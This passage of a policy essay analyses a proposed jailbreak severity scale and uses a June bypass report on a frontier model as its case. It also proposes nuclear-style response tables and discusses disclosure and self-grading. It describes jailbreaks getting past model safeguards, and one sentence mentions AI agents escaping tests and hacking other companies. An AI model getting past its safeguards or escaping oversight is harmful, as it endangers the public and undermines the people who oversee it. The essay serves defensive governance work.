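- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

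The grader adds up the scores to get a provisional level. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is.

Adding the scores is reasonable if each extra point means a risk several times larger, because adding points then has the same effect as multiplying risks. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the other factors are multiplied by zero, which is a good reason to stop scoring it.

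The sum can still mislead. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4. A secret, laborious technique that gave expert-level help with a single flaw could score as little as 4, while a public one that gave slight help with everything could score 13. If the single flaw were in software that most hospitals use, the secret technique could easily be more dangerous.

Anthropic deals with this by letting graders raise the provisional level but never lower it, so, like the captain, they may only be more cautious than the rule. They might raise it because one result is dangerous enough to need a response, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, because no repair is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse in combination with others that are still open. It is less clear whether anyone could raise the level of a jailbreak whose scoring had already stopped at zero.

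### The same behaviour, two scores

Capability gain depends on timing. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over a vast number of servers. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would have zero capability gain, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

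This is sensible for judging one jailbreak, but it means that the developer with the weakest safeguards lowers the scores for jailbreaks of everyone else's models. FAR.AI tested four leading models in July, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but that an attacker could reliably get past those on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. If an attacker can already get a certain kind of help from a cheaply jailbroken rival, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that gives the same help adds nothing.

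A low score is right for Fable 5 in that situation, because withdrawing it would achieve little. But every developer could correctly point to another developer's model in the same way, while attackers had all the help they wanted. A regulator would also need to measure what attackers can get from all available models together.

### What has happened to the scale since July

The idea has gained wider support. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The proposed criteria look much like three of Anthropic's axes. No US agency appears to have said publicly that it will use either scale to decide when to restrict a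 model.

Ferreira compares the Forum's proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two later systems. One estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days. In the other, users answer a series of questions to reach an instruction, such as "track" or "act". Security teams found uses for both because they cannot decide what to repair first from a severity score alone.

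Anthropic's draft has the same limitation, since it mostly grades jailbreaks without specifying the response. The company promises to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe class, and its example is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. By then, almost everyone would agree on the need to act. The difficult cases are less extreme, like the one in June.

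### Scoring the June report

Based on Anthropic's findings, the bypass Amazon reported scores zero for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same things. A zero there ends the scoring, so the bypass is rated CJS-0, the lowest level, even though it led to Fable 5's removal from the market.

The result depends on that one judgement. To change it, someone would have to show that the technique also works on tasks where the weaker models fail, such as finding flaws that usually only top experts can find. Anthropic's published comparisons don't settle whether it does, because they cover only the examples in Amazon's report. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a technique can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack needs. A test would therefore have to measure both whether each model succeeded and how quickly it worked.

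If capability gain were above zero, the other axes would matter too, but not all of them would support a high level. Breadth would probably score above zero because the technique found several flaws. Ease of weaponization might be low because Moussouris says the researchers did several steps by hand. Discoverability would be zero because Amazon kept the method confidential.

That last score shows a weakness in the draft. Amazon's researchers found the technique within about two days of the launch, which suggests others could have found it soon afterwards. A discoverability score should depend on how hard the technique was to find as well as whether the first finder kept quiet.

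Anthropic wrote the scale just after the government had taken its product off the market, and the scale's most important rule matches the company's main defence, that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. This does not make the rule wrong, and capability gain is also the first thing to ask about when judging whether a new restriction is overreach. But the overlap is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic do the scoring when the model is Anthropic's.

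### What a response table could have settled

A response table for jailbreaks would work like the action matrix for reactors. It would need to specify who decides, on what evidence, which narrower steps come before a shutdown, and when restrictions end. The table below is only an example, and its deadlines are invented.

| Level | Response | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet scored | Send all programming requests to an older model | Developer | When testers agree on a score, or after 72 hours |
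| CJS-0 | Record the jailbreak and repair it if the repair is cheap | Developer | No restriction |
| CJS-1 or 2 | Block the technique within 14 days | Developer, with checks by CAISI | When the technique stops working |
| CJS-3 | Keep programming requests on the older model until a repair is ready | CAISI | When CAISI's testers can no longer reproduce the jailbreak |
| CJS-4 | Suspend public access but keep it for vetted partners | Commerce Department, with the agreement of another department | After 14 days, unless officials renew it with written reasons |

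The row for jailbreaks not yet scored would have mattered most in June, when officials did not know whether the technique worked on harder tasks. A short, partial restriction would have given them time to find out, just as reactor operators have 24 hours to rule out a common cause.

That row also needs protection against false alarms, because programmers would hardly ever get the newer model if any complaint could trigger it. It could apply only when a tester on an agreed list has reproduced the jailbreak and the developer classes the result as high-risk. Amazon's report might have qualified, because it included code for exploiting a flaw.

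Officials learned of the bypass on Thursday 11 June, so the 72 hours would have ended on Sunday 14 June, the day Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington. If the table had been in force, CAISI and Anthropic would have spent those three days running the technique on tasks that Opus 4.8 can't do. If the technique had failed on all of them, the bypass would have been rated CJS-0 and programmers would have regained access to Fable 5. If it had succeeded, officials would have had much better grounds for going further.

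A response table would not have covered some officials' concern about Chinese access to Mythos 5, because such access is not a jailbreak. Those officials could still have imposed export controls, but they would have had to give that concern as their reason instead of relying on Amazon's report.

Others have begun to ask for this kind of preparation. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief in May 2026 on reporting and responding to incidents, and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, includes a call to "strengthen response readiness when safeguards fail". But neither organization can settle the government's part of the response, and in June the government's response cut off everyone's access to the model.

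### Does publishing a weakness help attackers?

A developer that says which safeguards matter most also tells attackers where to concentrate. Some people in the DNA synthesis field defend "strategic ambiguity" for a similar reason. If companies don't reveal whether or how they screen orders, someone trying to buy part of a dangerous virus can't easily tell which company won't notice.

The argument has some force for DNA, because every order reveals something about the buyer, and an attacker who guesses wrong may end up talking to the FBI. An attacker who guesses wrong with a chatbot risks much less, since they can usually rephrase the request and try again, or open a new account after a ban. Ambiguity therefore protects an AI model less well than it protects a DNA company.

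Ambiguity also has drawbacks in both fields. If nobody knows which DNA companies screen, a careful laboratory can't choose one that does, and officials can't tell how large the gap in screening is. The US policy of November 2026 removes some of this ambiguity by creating a public list of approved suppliers.

Nuclear plants are a possible model for deciding what to publish. Anyone can read how long a reactor may run without a generator, even though this reveals that the generator is important. The plans for guarding the plant against attack, however, are secret. For an AI model, the public part could contain the levels, the deadlines, the people who decide and the conditions for ending a restriction, since none of these helps anyone write a jailbreak. A confidential annex could hold the test results, the known gaps and any weakness that several safeguards share.

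Parts of this arrangement already exist. Anthropic published its August risk report with redactions and included a section explaining their scope. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement that lets member firms tell one another about jailbreaks and other weaknesses without publishing them. But an annex that only developers read would not have helped in June. Government testers need to read it before a crisis so that they can check the company's account of a bypass rather than first hear it during an argument.

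Publishing the table could also tempt a competitor or a hostile government to submit reports in the hope of triggering a restriction. This is another reason to require that a trusted tester reproduce the result first.

### Will developers mark their own work too kindly?

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave says that developers currently listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee to act. He reports that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he knows the process well but also has an interest in more outside testing.

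The rule against lowering a score helps only a little. It stops a company from negotiating the level down later, but it also gives the company more reason to set the first score too low. The easiest way to keep a jailbreak out of the system would be to give it a zero for capability gain.

Outsiders could therefore concentrate on the zeros. Suppose CAISI re-scored 30 of them, chosen at random, and agreed with every one. If 10 per cent of the zeros were too low, the chance of this would be only about 4 per cent (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). A small sample can thus rule out widespread leniency, but it could easily miss one serious case. For a disputed jailbreak of a powerful model, an outside tester should set the score from the start.

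*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, proposing that NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, with independent examiners working inside the companies. It bases this on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. The proposal would take the grading away from developers but give more power to the government, which was the other interested party in June and published even less of its evidence.

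### What if officials ignore the table?

A voluntary table can't stop a government that has the legal power to act. In June, the Commerce Department didn't need another department's approval, and officials who already wanted export controls might have imposed them regardless of any table.

Nuclear regulators have also departed from their plans, sometimes by being too lenient. In 2001 the NRC asked the owners of reactors prone to a certain kind of cracking to inspect for it by the end of the year. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wanted to wait until the following spring. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency agreed to let it run until mid-February. In March 2002, workers found that acid in leaking coolant had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The agency's inspector general later concluded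 that the agency's wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced its decision to allow the delay.

Although the original deadline did not prevent that decision, it made the departure visible and gave the inspector general a standard to judge it against. A response table for AI models could do the same. An official who wanted to suspend a model after a CJS-0 finding would have to explain whether the score was wrong or some other danger justified the order. This requirement would be stronger if Congress put it in law, with a deadline for the explanation and a right to challenge it in court, because without a law the table can at most make an unexplained departure embarrassing.

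### What if the failure is something new?

A table written in advance covers only the failures its writers could imagine. Hardly anyone drafting rules about jailbreaks in early 2026 would have included AI agents that escape from tests and hack other companies.

Reactor specifications deal with this through a default. In one NRC version, if a plant enters a condition that its specifications don't cover, operators have one hour to take the reactor out of operation, six more to bring it to hot shutdown and another 30 to cool it down, unless they correct the problem first. Minimum equipment lists for aircraft have a simpler default. Any equipment the aircraft needs to fly safely must work unless it is on the list. In both cases, people who meet something new have to be cautious until they understand it.

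An AI table needs a default too, but a badly chosen one would bring back the original problem. New kinds of failure are the most likely to alarm officials, and if the default were an indefinite shutdown, each one would lead to the harshest response in the table. The reactor default proceeds in steps over 37 hours, so operators have several chances to correct the fault before the plant is cold. A default for AI models could start by restricting the affected use, widen only if testers can't establish what happened, and lapse after a fixed time unless officials give reasons for extending it.

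Even then, if a jailbroken model could help someone cause a disaster within an hour, a 72-hour test period would be useless, and so would any response that depends on people noticing the jailbreak first. Before releasing the model, a developer would have to either withhold that ability from the public or show that the remaining safeguards would prevent the disaster if the filter failed.
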